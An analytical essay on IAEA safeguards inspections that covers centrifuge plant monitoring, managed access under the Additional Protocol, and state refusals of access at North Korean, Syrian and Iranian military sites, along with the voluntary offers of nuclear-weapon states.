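Later that month, the two sides reached an agreement that apparently let Brazil shroud the bearings in the plant's first module. MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that Resende would enrich small amounts of uranium for six to eight months before moving to larger quantities. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

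Each side presented the result as its own success. Brazilian officials said the agency had become more flexible, and its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, replied that it would not compromise on the technical requirements for ensuring that no material was diverted. Both could be right, since Brazil kept its bearings out of sight and inspectors saw the pipes and valves, where they would look for signs of a rearranged cascade. The main drawback for the agency was that an operator could also hide something behind the panels, so inspectors had to rely more on tracing what went in and out.

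### Keeping the drawings at the plant

Screens don't protect secrets in documents that the operator sends to the IAEA. The NRC's procedure for withholding such documents is set out in 10 CFR 75.13, a federal rule that dates from July 1980, a few months before the Hexapartite talks began. It covers information "of particular sensitivity" that a company normally keeps confidential and asks the regulator not to send.

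When the company submits the information, it must identify the document, or the relevant part of it, and give full reasons for its request, not just a general claim of commercial secrecy. The regulator then weighs the company's competitive position and other legitimate concerns against the US commitment to cooperate with the IAEA. If it grants the request, it chooses a place where the information will "remain readily available" for the agency to examine.

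This removes the operator's risk of a leak from the IAEA's files in Vienna, but the inspector still reads the drawing and can remember some of it. The rule also lets the NRC go further, on its own initiative or at a company's request, and decide that the IAEA will neither receive nor examine certain information, where the safeguards agreements permit.

INFCIRC/153 also lets a state draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure the material entering and leaving without following it through. This works well for checking declared material, but less well in a cascade hall, where the agency also has to know what the machines are doing.

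### Monitoring from outside the hall

The agency has added a good deal to the Hexapartite approach since 1983. Since 1996, inspectors have taken environmental swabs in cascade halls to detect enrichment above the declared level. Traces can remain after such enrichment ends, so an operator can no longer count on avoiding detection by doing it when no inspector is present.

To deal with undeclared feed, the agency adopted random inspections and the "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator enters details of the cylinders each day, before knowing whether inspectors will come. Inspectors who come compare the entries with the cylinders on site. The operator has to keep each cylinder long enough for inspectors to have a reasonable chance of checking it. Boyer, Gordon and Jo calculated a holding time of 32 days with six inspections a year, but only 14 days with fourteen inspections.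 A company that wants to ship its product quickly therefore has a reason to accept more visits.

Inspections are harder to time at larger plants. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) concludes that surprise visits can catch high enrichment only if a bomb's worth takes about 20 to 30 days to make, which is likely only at small plants. Goldston and colleagues estimate that a 500-tonne plant with a month's product in stock could make about 1.7 bombs' worth in three days once the operator had repiped it. By that estimate, even this plant would be too fast for surprise visits, and the Hexapartite participants set their visit frequencies for plants twice its size. The inspectors' best chance would be to arrive during the repiping, but neither paper gives a firm figure for how long that would take.

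Instruments can fill some of the gap, and many work outside the cascade hall. An online enrichment monitor, which the agency first announced for Iran in 2016, clamps onto a header pipe. Its radiation detector measures how much uranium-235 is in the gas, and temperature and pressure readings show how much gas there is. The ratio gives the enrichment. Twenty-four monitors would cover the reference plant. Load cells, which weigh the cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations, would add a running account of the flow. The agency would have to share them with the operator, however, so it could not treat them as fully independent.

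Monitoring of this kind keeps people away from the machines, but its continuous record of flows creates a new secret by showing how the plant is running from day to day. Boyer and colleagues at Los Alamos suggest that a worried operator could ask to send the IAEA only a colour each day, from green for normal to red for a serious loss of data, and supply the inspection data less often. They acknowledge that inspectors can't use a colour to confirm that the instruments worked properly. The delay can also make an equipment failure more serious. At a 9,000-tonne plant that transmits data weekly, a single failure could leave 96 cylinders unmonitored.

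New instruments can also reveal too much. The agency has used a laser scanner to compare plants with their declared designs. The scanner's images capture intricate details, so they need to be controlled as carefully as the drawings. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have taken a more discreet approach, measuring the gas pressure in a pipe from the outside with sensors that detect the pipe's slight stretching.

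None of this has made surprise visits unnecessary. An operator could announce that a unit was shut for maintenance, then repipe it without the enrichment monitors and load cells detecting the change. The agency could send inspectors every time, but that would be expensive for both sides at a plant with frequent shutdowns. Goldston and colleagues propose looking for hydrogen fluoride, which forms when workers open the pipes and uranium hexafluoride meets damp air. Detecting it could help the agency decide when to ask for entry to the hall.

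## How managed access works

When inspectors come for complementary access, a state with an Additional Protocol has the right, under Article 7 of the model protocol, to ask for something similar to the panels Brazil had to bargain for at Resende. That right makes it harder for the state to argue that it can protect a secret only by refusing entry.

### What Article 7 allows

The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, lets a state request managed access to stop proliferation-sensitive information from spreading, to comply with safety or physical protection rules, or to protect trade secrets and other commercially sensitive information. The agency must then make arrangements with the state. These may not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to give "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to settle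 a question about the state's declarations.

Managed access limits only what inspectors learn during the visit. As Rosenthal and colleagues point out, the state must still declare everything about the place that the protocol requires. A company that makes centrifuge rotor tubes can curtain off its machines, but the state can't leave the factory out of its declaration.

General national security is not one of the grounds for managed access. Suppose inspectors want to swab a workshop on an air base where technicians also repair a secret radar. The radar has nothing to do with making weapons material and endangers nobody, so on a strict reading the state may have no right to cover it. In practice this would rarely matter, because inspectors don't need to see the radar and the protocol's preamble directs the agency to respect security rules. The state also decides for itself which information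 is commercially sensitive, so it could plausibly call the radar its manufacturer's trade secret. But it cannot invoke national security without explaining what it needs to hide.

### How the negotiators chose the grounds

The agency's secretariat first thought that the protocol needed no article on managed access. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state can already limit access in "unusual circumstances" if it promptly makes arrangements that let the agency do its job. The IAEA's examples are a natural disaster and an accident at a plant. The Director General must report each such arrangement to the Board, but Article 7 does not require this for managed access. The secretariat added an article to its second draft because the protocol would give the agency so much more information.

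An explanatory paper accompanying the first draft listed national security among the interests that managed access could protect, but the article in the second draft covered only safety and commercial secrets. Member states negotiated the final text in Committee 24 between July 1996 and April 1997, and several states without nuclear weapons asked to add more grounds for managed access. Belgium wanted to add physical protection, and Australia asked for national security to be included. Germany wanted to add proliferation-sensitive information, mainly to protect centrifuge technology, and later proposed adding "classified" information as well.

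The Netherlands objected that a state could label anything as classified. The United States was willing to add physical protection and proliferation-sensitive information as grounds for managed access, but warned against making everything subject to it. The secretariat also insisted on a definite list, because an open-ended right would undermine the wider access the protocol was meant to provide.

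The arguments for physical protection were more specific. Germany pointed out that some site maps were not supposed to leave the premises. Australia added that plants in tense regions might need stricter protection than most, and that inspectors did not need to know the details.

In October 1996, the chairman put "information related to national security interests" in square brackets to show that the committee had not agreed on it. Australia, which had first suggested the phrase, then opposed it because states could interpret it in different ways. In January 1997, Australia proposed physical protection and proliferation-sensitive information instead. Germany supported the change, and the committee adopted the three grounds in the present text. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the negotiators deliberately left out categories they found too vague.

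Germany tried to make managed access compulsory, but the IAEA secretariat replied that it could not insist that states accept it. This leaves a gap in the protection of proliferation-sensitive information. A careless government may not ask to screen its centrifuges from inspectors, even though a leaked design would endanger other countries too.

### The chemical weapons precedent

Others had used managed access before the IAEA did. Rosenthal and colleagues, in their history of the years before the negotiation, list the agency's interest in the Chemical Weapons Convention among the early steps of 1991 to 1993. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lets one member request a "challenge inspection" of another that it suspects of cheating. The United States also told Committee 24 that managed access had worked in its arms control inspections with the former Soviet Union.

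*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the convention's rules, which are much more detailed than Article 7. A state may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. It may ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

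| | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The IAEA | Another member state |
| Time before access | Normally 24 hours' notice, or two on a site where inspectors are already working | At least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, then up to 108 hours |
| National security | Not a ground for managed access | A ground for managed access |
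| If the state hides something | Inspectors must still be able to do what is necessary | The state must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way |

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state more room to hide things than Article 7 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol does, partly because an accuser starts the inspection and may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. A government that has to open a military base at a rival's request will want to protect more than trade secrets. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Article 7 does not explicitly require this.

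The rules for challenge inspections have had little use. No member had requested one by April 2018, when the American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the coalition should have requested one instead. IAEA inspectors make complementary access visits every year, so Article 7, though brief, has had far more practical testing.

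### A visit, step by step

A hypothetical factory makes rotor tubes from carbon fibre. It holds no nuclear material and is not on a nuclear site, but the state has declared it and reported its output as 2,000 tubes a year. The IAEA then learns that the factory has bought enough fibre for 3,000.

The agency must first give the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of a visit. The state answers that the extra fibre went into aircraft parts made in the same building, and the agency decides to check. It sends the usual 24 hours' notice, which must also list what inspectors will do. They must come during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The state may send escorts, who must not delay them. (In the United States, the law reproduced by CounselStack also requires the notice to the site's owner to explain why the location was selected and to name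 the inspectors.)

Committee 24 argued over the shorter notice period for nuclear sites where inspectors are already working. Iraq had carried out some of its secret work in buildings next to ones the agency was inspecting, which is a good reason to let inspectors into adjacent buildings quickly. The secretariat had wanted no notice at all when inspectors were already on site. It argued that an inspector who asked what was behind a door in a control room should not have to wait a day, but that a locked building next door might need some notice.

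Several states wanted at least 24 hours' notice everywhere, and Syria and Saudi Arabia argued for 48 or even 72. But in the agency's field trials, inspectors already at a location got into other places on the site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The committee settled on two hours' notice for such access, or less in circumstances the agency judges exceptional. The trials suggest that two hours is enough time to let inspectors in, but they don't show that it is enough to screen a hall full of machines from view, which was reportedly Brazil's worry at Resende.

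At the factory, the state asks for managed access to protect the way the company winds its fibre. It may have already named the factory in its declaration as a place where it would want managed access, so that both sides could prepare. Belgium, Germany and Korea wanted to drop the provision for naming sites in advance from the protocol, but the secretariat reported that states had used it easily in the trials and that it had prevented surprises. If the state did not name the factory, the two sides have to work out the arrangements at short notice, perhaps at the gate. The protocol sets no deadline for requesting managed access, and Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the negotiating record about how to fit these talks into a short notice period.

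A sensible discussion starts with what inspectors need to find out, which here is how many tubes the factory makes. They don't need to see the winding pattern for that, so the company can drape the winding machines, switch off their control screens and lead inspectors along a route that passes the stores of fibre and finished tubes. The inspectors count the tubes and check the production and shipping records, with prices and customers' names covered. They also ask to see the aircraft parts.

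Perhaps the factory has twelve locked storerooms, and the company says they hold designs for other customers. The inspectors could agree to enter only four, chosen at random on the spot. If the company had hidden the missing tubes in one room, they would have a one-in-three chance of finding them. If the tubes filled three rooms, the chance that inspectors would open at least one of those rooms would be:

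1 − (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 75%

Random choice therefore works best against a violation that takes up a lot of space. It also works only if nobody moves the tubes after the inspectors have chosen, so someone has to watch the other doors.

Photographs are harder to allow because a picture of a machine can be enlarged and studied later. The IAEA equips inspectors for these visits with a camera, a laser distance meter, a GPS device, a voice recorder, a radiation detector and a swab kit. A state could ask them to leave the camera outside and take swabs instead. At a place the state has never declared, the protocol itself requires inspectors to start with swabs, and they may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't resolve the question.

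Swabs are a good substitute when inspectors need to know whether anyone has handled uranium in a room. They are little help at the rotor factory, because a thousand undeclared tubes would leave no uranium on the walls. Inspectors there have to rely on counting tubes and checking records, so they should be slower to accept being kept out of a room.

The agency must tell the state within 60 days what it did during the visit. If it had raised a question, it must also report the results on that question within 30 days of establishing them.

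### Who decides that inspectors have seen enough

Under Article 7, the state decides which details are sensitive, and the agency decides what inspectors must do to answer their question. Greece proposed putting the second point in writing by adding that the agency could carry out the activities "it deems necessary". The chairman thought this superfluous because there was already a general understanding that the agency would decide. Rosenthal and colleagues also read the record as leaving this decision to the agency, without exceptions.

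Greece was probably right to want the words in the text. A state that disagrees with an inspector today can point to Article 7, which doesn't say who decides, while the agency has to cite the minutes of a 1990s committee. In any case, inspectors have no power to remove a curtain themselves. The agency can insist that it has not seen enough, but the state still controls physical access.

The state's duty is also weaker at some places. On a nuclear site, it must give access to any building, subject only to managed access. At the rotor factory, or at an undeclared place that inspectors want to swab, a state that is "unable" to provide access must instead make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. It might offer the factory's records, or samples from a neighbouring plot. The protocol doesn't define "unable", so states and inspectors can disagree about when it applies at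 military sites such as Iran's Parchin base.

If the question stays open, the agency can ask for more information or another visit. It can also seek a special inspection under the comprehensive agreement, which may take inspectors beyond the places they routinely visit. The two sides must consult at once, but the extra access needs the state's agreement. If they can't agree, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. The Board can also call on the state to act without delay if it decides that action is essential and urgent. The IAEA acknowledges that special inspections have been rare.

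For most states, a more realistic penalty is that the agency won't reach its broader conclusion about them. This matters to a government that wants to reassure its neighbours or uranium suppliers, but much less to one already under suspicion.

### Whether a cover can hide the violation

Managed access can hide evidence if the thing being covered is also what inspectors need to see. The drapes over the winding machines are fairly harmless, because inspectors can check the factory's output without seeing the machines. But the missing tubes could be inside a locked storeroom. The company might let an inspector look in from the doorway, as the chemical rules suggest. The inspector would probably notice a thousand rotor tubes from there, but would struggle to make out the details of another customer's designs.

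Advance notice can be a bigger problem than the covers. A lorry could take the tubes away during the 24 hours before inspectors arrive, and no swab would reveal they had been there. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly deals with this by requiring the inspected state, within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, to start recording vehicles that leave the site. The Additional Protocol has no such rule. Uranium is harder to remove without trace, so managed access is more reliable for finding undeclared material than undeclared equipment.

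Covering equipment doesn't help when inspectors need the same information the company wants to hide. To determine whether a rotor is the declared model or a more powerful one, for example, they may have to learn its length and diameter, which are among the details the company most wants to protect. Inspectors must then either learn the dimensions or leave the question unanswered, unless both sides trust an instrument that can compare the rotor with the declared model and show only whether they match.

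## Refusing access to military sites

Managed access helps only once a state has agreed to let inspectors in. North Korea, Syria and Iran have all refused access to military sites where the IAEA suspected nuclear work, arguing that such sites were outside its remit. Inspectors have since learned what Syria was hiding.

### What the agreements say

Comprehensive safeguards agreements contain no general exemption for military sites. The closest provision is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, which lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as a submarine reactor. The state must first make an arrangement with the agency about that material, and the paragraph gives the state no right to close a base to inspectors. When Syria claimed that it owed no more information about four places because they were military, the IAEA (2009) replied that the agreement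 did not limit access "simply because they may be military related".

Exempting military bases would also keep inspectors out of some of the most likely places to find a nuclear weapons programme. Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, points out in *IAEA Safeguards* that a country's armed forces would probably be involved in any such programme. Goldschmidt accepts that bases also hold secrets irrelevant to an investigation, and recommends managed access to protect them.

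Military sites have no exemption from inspection, but inspectors can't enter any site they choose. In September 2005, the agency asked Iran for access to certain military-owned workshops as one of several "transparency measures" that went beyond the formal requirements of its agreements. In doing so, it came close to admitting that Iran could lawfully refuse. The agency's Statute gives inspectors broader rights, letting them go anywhere, see any data and speak to anyone, at any time, if their work requires it. Goldschmidt thinks the Statute should prevail over the narrower agreements, but says the secretariat has not felt able to act on it.

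The agency's strongest power under a comprehensive agreement is the special inspection. It can request one if its information, including what it learns from routine inspections, is "not adequate" for it to do its job. If the state still refuses after the Board has called for urgent access, the Board can report the state to the UN Security Council. Rosenthal and colleagues write that special inspections came to be seen as confrontational, to be used only when the Director General had a compelling case for the Board. FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) counted only two, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Romania's new government had itself asked for the inspection there, to clear up what the Ceaușescu regime had done, so only the North Korean request tested what happens when a state resists.

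### The fear of espionage

States reply that unlimited access would invite spying. The agency has no satellites or agents of its own, and often learns of a suspicious building from a government that has both. In 1993, North Korea objected that the request to visit its sites rested on intelligence from the United States, with which it was technically still at war. A hostile government could in principle name a building it wants to know about, wait for the agency to inspect it, and then read the result in a report to the Board.

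Syria had some reason to worry about this. In a November 2008 letter, it complained that the results of swabs from one of its sites had leaked to the media, and said it suspected others of using the agency's work for political purposes. But the leak concerned uranium particles, which inspectors had come to look for, and didn't reveal anything about Syria's weapons or troops.

The espionage argument is strongest against unlimited access, which the IAEA seldom requests. A government that could send inspectors to base after base would soon learn a lot about its rival's army. It would learn far less from one visit to a named building by inspectors who carry swabs and follow a fixed route. A state that fears espionage therefore has good reason to limit the number of visits and what inspectors carry, but it needs a further reason to refuse a single visit under those conditions.

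### Telling a secret from a pretext

A state with an innocent military secret and a state with a hidden nuclear plant both want to keep inspectors out, but only the innocent state would benefit if the agency could answer its question some other way. How a state acts around the time it refuses access can therefore help show which kind it is.

- Another way to answer the question. An innocent state can offer records, swabs from outside the building or a visit under managed access. If it can't think of anything, it should at least discuss what the agency proposes.
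- Changes to the site. Armies repair and rebuild their bases all the time, so building work alone means little. It is more suspicious if the work starts soon after a request for access and removes what inspectors would have sampled.
- Changes in the reason. A state may discover a new objection, but if it moves to another reason whenever the agency answers the last one, it probably wants to refuse whatever the reason.
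- Comparable sites. A state that has opened one military building can't easily say that it never opens military buildings. It has to explain what is special about the one it keeps closed.

A determined cheat can pass some of these tests, for instance by opening buildings that it knows are clean.

### North Korea's waste sites

North Korea told the agency in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single campaign. The agency's analysis of samples did not fit this account and suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared. Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, which would help inspectors work out how much the country had produced.

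The agency asked to see two places at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that it thought were connected with this waste. North Korea allowed brief visits on 11 and 14 September. According to the IAEA, one place was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, inspectors saw only the visible part of what seemed to be a one-storey building under military control.

The agency then tried to arrange another informal visit by officials, which it hoped North Korea would find less dramatic than a special inspection. A mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 made no progress. On 9 February, Director General Hans Blix formally requested access to two locations that the agency believed held nuclear waste. According to the United Nations, North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but would not open the sites. It said they were military installations.

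Blix took the refusal to the Board with satellite photographs. A former agency official interviewed by PNNL recalls that the photographs showed the waste area, and then the same ground covered with earth, grass and trees. They persuaded the Board, which endorsed the request on 25 February. On 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. A week later the agency offered to consider arrangements to protect any military aspects of the two sites, but received no reply.

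North Korea does badly on most of the tests. It was willing to talk about the plutonium, but talks could not replace samples of the waste, and it ignored the offer to protect its military secrets. Someone had also planted trees over the evidence. Its military objection was hard to reconcile with its decision in September to let inspectors into part of a building under military control. The visit that found nothing nuclear counts in its favour. It shows that the agency's suspicions can be wrong, and that a state can quickly clear up a mistaken one by allowing access.

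Nobody outside North Korea knows what samples of the waste would have shown. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the plutonium programme but put off inspection of the two sites, and inspectors never sampled them. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The test makes an innocent explanation for the refusal much harder to believe, but it doesn't show how much plutonium the country was hiding in 1992.

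### Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Several weeks later, President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that it was "related to the military", according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026). He also said that it was unfinished and had no soldiers or air defences. By late October, satellite images showed that Syria had cleared and levelled the ground.

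The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) reports that in April 2008 the agency received information that the building had been a nuclear reactor. On 2 May, the agency asked to visit Dair Alzour and three other locations that some member states had linked to that site. Syria allowed one visit to Dair Alzour, on 23 June, and let inspectors enter every remaining building and take swabs. It provided no documents about the destroyed building and did not open the other three locations. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at those three locations shortly after the agency's request.

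Syria's reasons kept changing. In June, it said the building could not have been a reactor because the area lacked reliable electricity and treated water. But inspectors had seen enough pumping capacity for the alleged 25-megawatt reactor and enough electricity to run the pumps. In July, Syria said a second visit would have to wait for arrangements with "the bodies concerned". In August, it said the visit would depend on the results of the swabs.

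The swabs contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria replied in November that the particles could only have come from the Israeli missiles. In its August 2009 report, the IAEA gave this explanation a low probability. By then Syria had also said that its written accord with the agency allowed only one visit, according to Dawn's *Syria refuses to allow more IAEA inspections*. Trend (2008) reported that Syria's nuclear chief, Ibrahim Othman, ruled out inspections of the other locations because they were military installations.

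Assad's own description of the building as empty and undefended weakens the military argument. If he was right, it is hard to see what secret remained there after Israel bombed the building and Syria removed the ruins. The other locations might still have held secrets, but the agency repeatedly offered managed access to them, as the IAEA's February 2010 report records, and Syria would not hold substantive talks.

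The agency never requested a special inspection. In November 2008, a senior UN official told the Arms Control Association that one was unlikely in the near future. The Board instead declared Syria in breach of its obligations in June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council. The dispute then made no progress for more than a decade.

The Syrian case began to progress in 2024, Assad's last year in power, when Syria let inspectors take swabs at three locations other than the reactor site. At one of them, the IAEA found a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making reactor fuel. The government that replaced Assad in December promised full cooperation. Inspectors took more samples at the same location in 2025 and planned to return to Dair Alzour.

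In July 2026, the new government told the agency about another undeclared site. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. The agency also established the purposes of the three locations it had asked to visit in 2008. One was for converting uranium or making fuel, and another was a temporary store for construction material. The third had stored material going to and from the reactor site, and Syria had planned to use the location for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel.

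The agency had been right about all three locations, though one held only building supplies. Syria had offered its military explanation as proof that there was nothing nuclear at the sites, and that claim was false, even though the army may have run them. Director General Rafael Grossi called the reactor almost complete and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but said that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged", as Murphy (2026) reports in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*.

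On 9 September 2026, the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach, according to Murphy's *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). The agency had waited eighteen years for answers and got them within two years of a change of government. Some questions remain open, and in Britain's statement to the Board, Farrey (2026) asked for further updates, including on where the uranium had come from.

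### Iran's military complex at Parchin

Parchin, a large complex south-east of Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives, is a harder case because Iran did let inspectors in. In January 2005, it let them choose one of four areas that interested them, and they visited five buildings there. They visited more buildings that November. Swabs from both visits showed no nuclear material.

In November 2011, the IAEA reported information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber at Parchin in 2000 for explosive tests relevant to nuclear weapons. The chamber was reportedly in a building that inspectors had not visited in 2005. The agency asked to see it in January and February 2012, and Iran refused. Iranian officials said that Parchin was a military site where access took time to arrange, that Iran could not allow repeated visits, and that the two sides first had to agree on how to handle all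 the agency's remaining questions.

This argument has some merit. Iran had already opened the complex twice, and inspectors had found nothing. If a state has to reopen a base whenever a foreign intelligence service names another building, the inspections may never end. But the agency had a question about a specific building, and it could not answer that question from the earlier visits.

Iran's next actions are harder to defend. After February 2012, satellite images showed Iran demolishing structures around the building, removing soil and later laying asphalt. Iran denied hiding anything, and in 2015 described some of the work as road repairs. Routine work could explain any one of these changes, but together they removed much of what inspectors would have wanted to swab.

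The two sides finally reached an arrangement alongside the 2015 nuclear deal. That September, Iranian technicians took swabs at places the agency considered relevant while the agency monitored the work. Director General Yukiya Amano visited the building on 20 September and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation.

The arrangement caused a dispute about chain of custody, the record of who has held a sample from collection until it reaches the laboratory. Critics said a suspect should not collect the evidence against itself. Olli Heinonen, the former safeguards chief, said he could think of no similar concession to any other country. Iran's atomic energy organisation intensified the dispute by announcing that no inspectors had been present when its experts took the samples.

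Amano replied that the agency could confirm the integrity of the sampling and the authenticity of the samples. On this view, it doesn't much matter who holds the cloth, provided that the agency chooses the spot, watches throughout and takes the sealed bag. A camera could catch a technician swapping cloths or wiping the wrong wall, but it would be less likely to show that the technician had pressed too lightly to pick anything up. Having an inspector do the wiping would remove that doubt.

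The laboratory found two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, which is weak evidence that Iran had not simply handed over clean cloths. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the agency said that the particles were too few to indicate that anyone had used nuclear material there. It also said that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building as a store for chemicals used in explosives, and that the work done since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

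That last finding matters more than the dispute over who took the samples, because renovating a wall could remove or cover the evidence even if an inspector had full custody of the swab. Samples from an untouched building might not have settled the matter either, because a weapons developer can run such explosive tests with another heavy metal instead of uranium, leaving no uranium to find.

Later evidence came from Iranian nuclear files that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. According to FDD, the files indicate that Iran ran more explosive tests at Parchin than the agency had reported. They also describe a tunnel complex there, probably intended for making uranium parts for weapons. FDD campaigned against the nuclear deal and wanted tougher inspections, so it had a reason to interpret the files in the way most damaging to Iran. However, it reports that American and British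 intelligence officials considered the files genuine.

The files also contain what FDD calls "deception folders", in which Iranian officials recorded the false information they had given the agency so that they could repeat it consistently. A state that keeps such records can more easily keep its story consistent, so consistency is only modest evidence of honesty.

Iran's record at Parchin is therefore mixed. It opened comparable buildings and eventually offered another way to answer the question, which is more than North Korea did. But the offer came more than three years late, after Iran had largely rebuilt the site. The delay damaged the investigation more than an outright refusal would have if Iran had left the site alone.

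### What a refusal proves

A refusal is some evidence that a state is hiding nuclear work, but how much depends on how often innocent states also refuse. In a hypothetical group of 100 states that the agency suspects of hiding nuclear work at a military site, 10 are guilty. If 9 of the guilty states refuse access, and so do 45 of the 90 innocent ones, only 9 of the 54 refusals come from guilty states. A state that refuses then has a one in six chance of being guilty, not much more than the one in ten chance before it refused.

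Suppose that 6 of the guilty states that refuse access also clear their sites, but only 5 of the innocent ones do. Then 6 of the 11 states that both refuse and clear their sites are guilty, or slightly more than half. The numbers are invented, but they show why the bulldozing at Dair Alzour and Parchin is stronger evidence of guilt than the refusals of access there.

Managed access also changes the calculation. If the agency offers to keep secret items covered, fewer innocent states have a reason to refuse. Suppose only 9 of the 90 innocent states still refuse, while the guilty states behave as before. Half of all refusals would then come from guilty states. An offer of managed access is therefore useful even when the state turns it down, provided the offer is serious and comes early. In North Korea's case, it came after the Board had found the country in breach.

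A refusal can still mislead inspectors. Iraq obstructed them for years after destroying its banned weapons, partly because it did not want its enemies to know how weak it was. Even a well-founded suspicion may be wrong about the details. One suspected location in Syria turned out to be a builder's store.

If a state blocks the access needed to answer a question, the agency cannot report that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, whatever the motive for the refusal. The refusal may also break the safeguards agreement, regardless of what is in the building. Neither conclusion shows that the state is making a bomb, and a government that wants to justify sanctions or an attack on that ground needs more evidence than the refusal itself.

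Goldschmidt wanted a refusal to have consequences that did not depend on guessing why the state had refused. In 2008 he proposed that the Security Council agree in advance that any state found in breach of its safeguards agreement must temporarily give the agency much wider access, including to military sites. If the state still did not cooperate, the Council would order it to suspend sensitive nuclear work, and then order other countries to suspend military cooperation with it. Access would return to normal once the agency was satisfied.

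The proposal would give states more to lose by delaying, which might have mattered in Syria. But the Security Council would still have to pass a resolution in each case, and any of its five permanent members could veto it to protect a friendly state. Goldschmidt himself thought that states break the rules partly because they hope for such a veto.

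## National-security exclusions in nuclear-weapon states

The five nuclear-weapon states may lawfully close a site to the IAEA on national-security grounds, which Syria tried to do without that right. They still let inspectors into some of their civil plants, a practice that began as a response to commercial complaints in the 1960s.

### Sharing the commercial burden

In 1967, while governments were negotiating the NPT, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that only states without nuclear weapons would have to accept safeguards. According to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, a history by the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, they feared that inspections would disrupt commercial plants and that inspectors who saw the plants and their records would compromise trade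 secrets. American and British competitors would face neither problem.

The negotiators could not agree on a treaty clause to fix this. On 2 December, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all nuclear activities in the United States except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The offers would expose American and British companies to the same risk as Japanese and German ones, but would not make Japanese or German secrets any safer.

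Accepting the offers in full would have required the agency to double its safeguards budget, because the two countries had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states together. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, and the agency adopted those criteria. Inspectors in the United States would therefore concentrate on plants with valuable trade secrets, whether or not anyone was likely to divert material from them. The criteria were poorly suited to catching cheating, but they were a reasonable way to share the commercial burden of inspection.

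In early 1981, the IAEA chose two power reactors and one fuel plant from an American list of more than 200 facilities. It then changed its selection about every two years until 1988. It also chose two more fuel plants that had to supply design information and accounts but had no routine inspections. From 1983 to 1985, the United States accepted unannounced visits by inspectors to the cascade halls of the centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, the kind of visit that the Hexapartite participants had just recommended.

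The commercial purpose later faded. In 1993, President Bill Clinton offered to place material that the American military no longer needed under IAEA safeguards. Hirsch (2004) reports in *The IAEA Additional Protocol* that every IAEA inspection in the United States since then had been at the US government's request, to check such material. Hirsch counts only 18 inspections since 1980, although more than 250 facilities were eligible. The 18 are probably facilities rather than visits, since inspectors would have visited Portsmouth alone several times. Either way, most American nuclear companies were unlikely to be inspected.

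### Five different offers

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually signed voluntary offer agreements, but only Britain and the United States offered their whole civil nuclear industries. The table also shows which parts of the Additional Protocol each state said in 1997 it would accept, according to Rosenthal and colleagues.

| State | Agreement in force | What is eligible for safeguards | Offer on the Additional Protocol, 1997 |
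|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1978, replaced at the end of 2020 | All civil material, apart from national-security exclusions | Measures for work involving non-nuclear-weapon states, including complementary access |
| United States | 1980 | All facilities without direct national-security significance | The whole protocol, apart from national-security exclusions |
| France | 1981 | Material that France designates | Similar to the British offer |
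| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1985 | Civil facilities that the government designates | Similar, but without complementary access |
| China | 1989 | Civil facilities that the government designates | Similar, but without complementary access |

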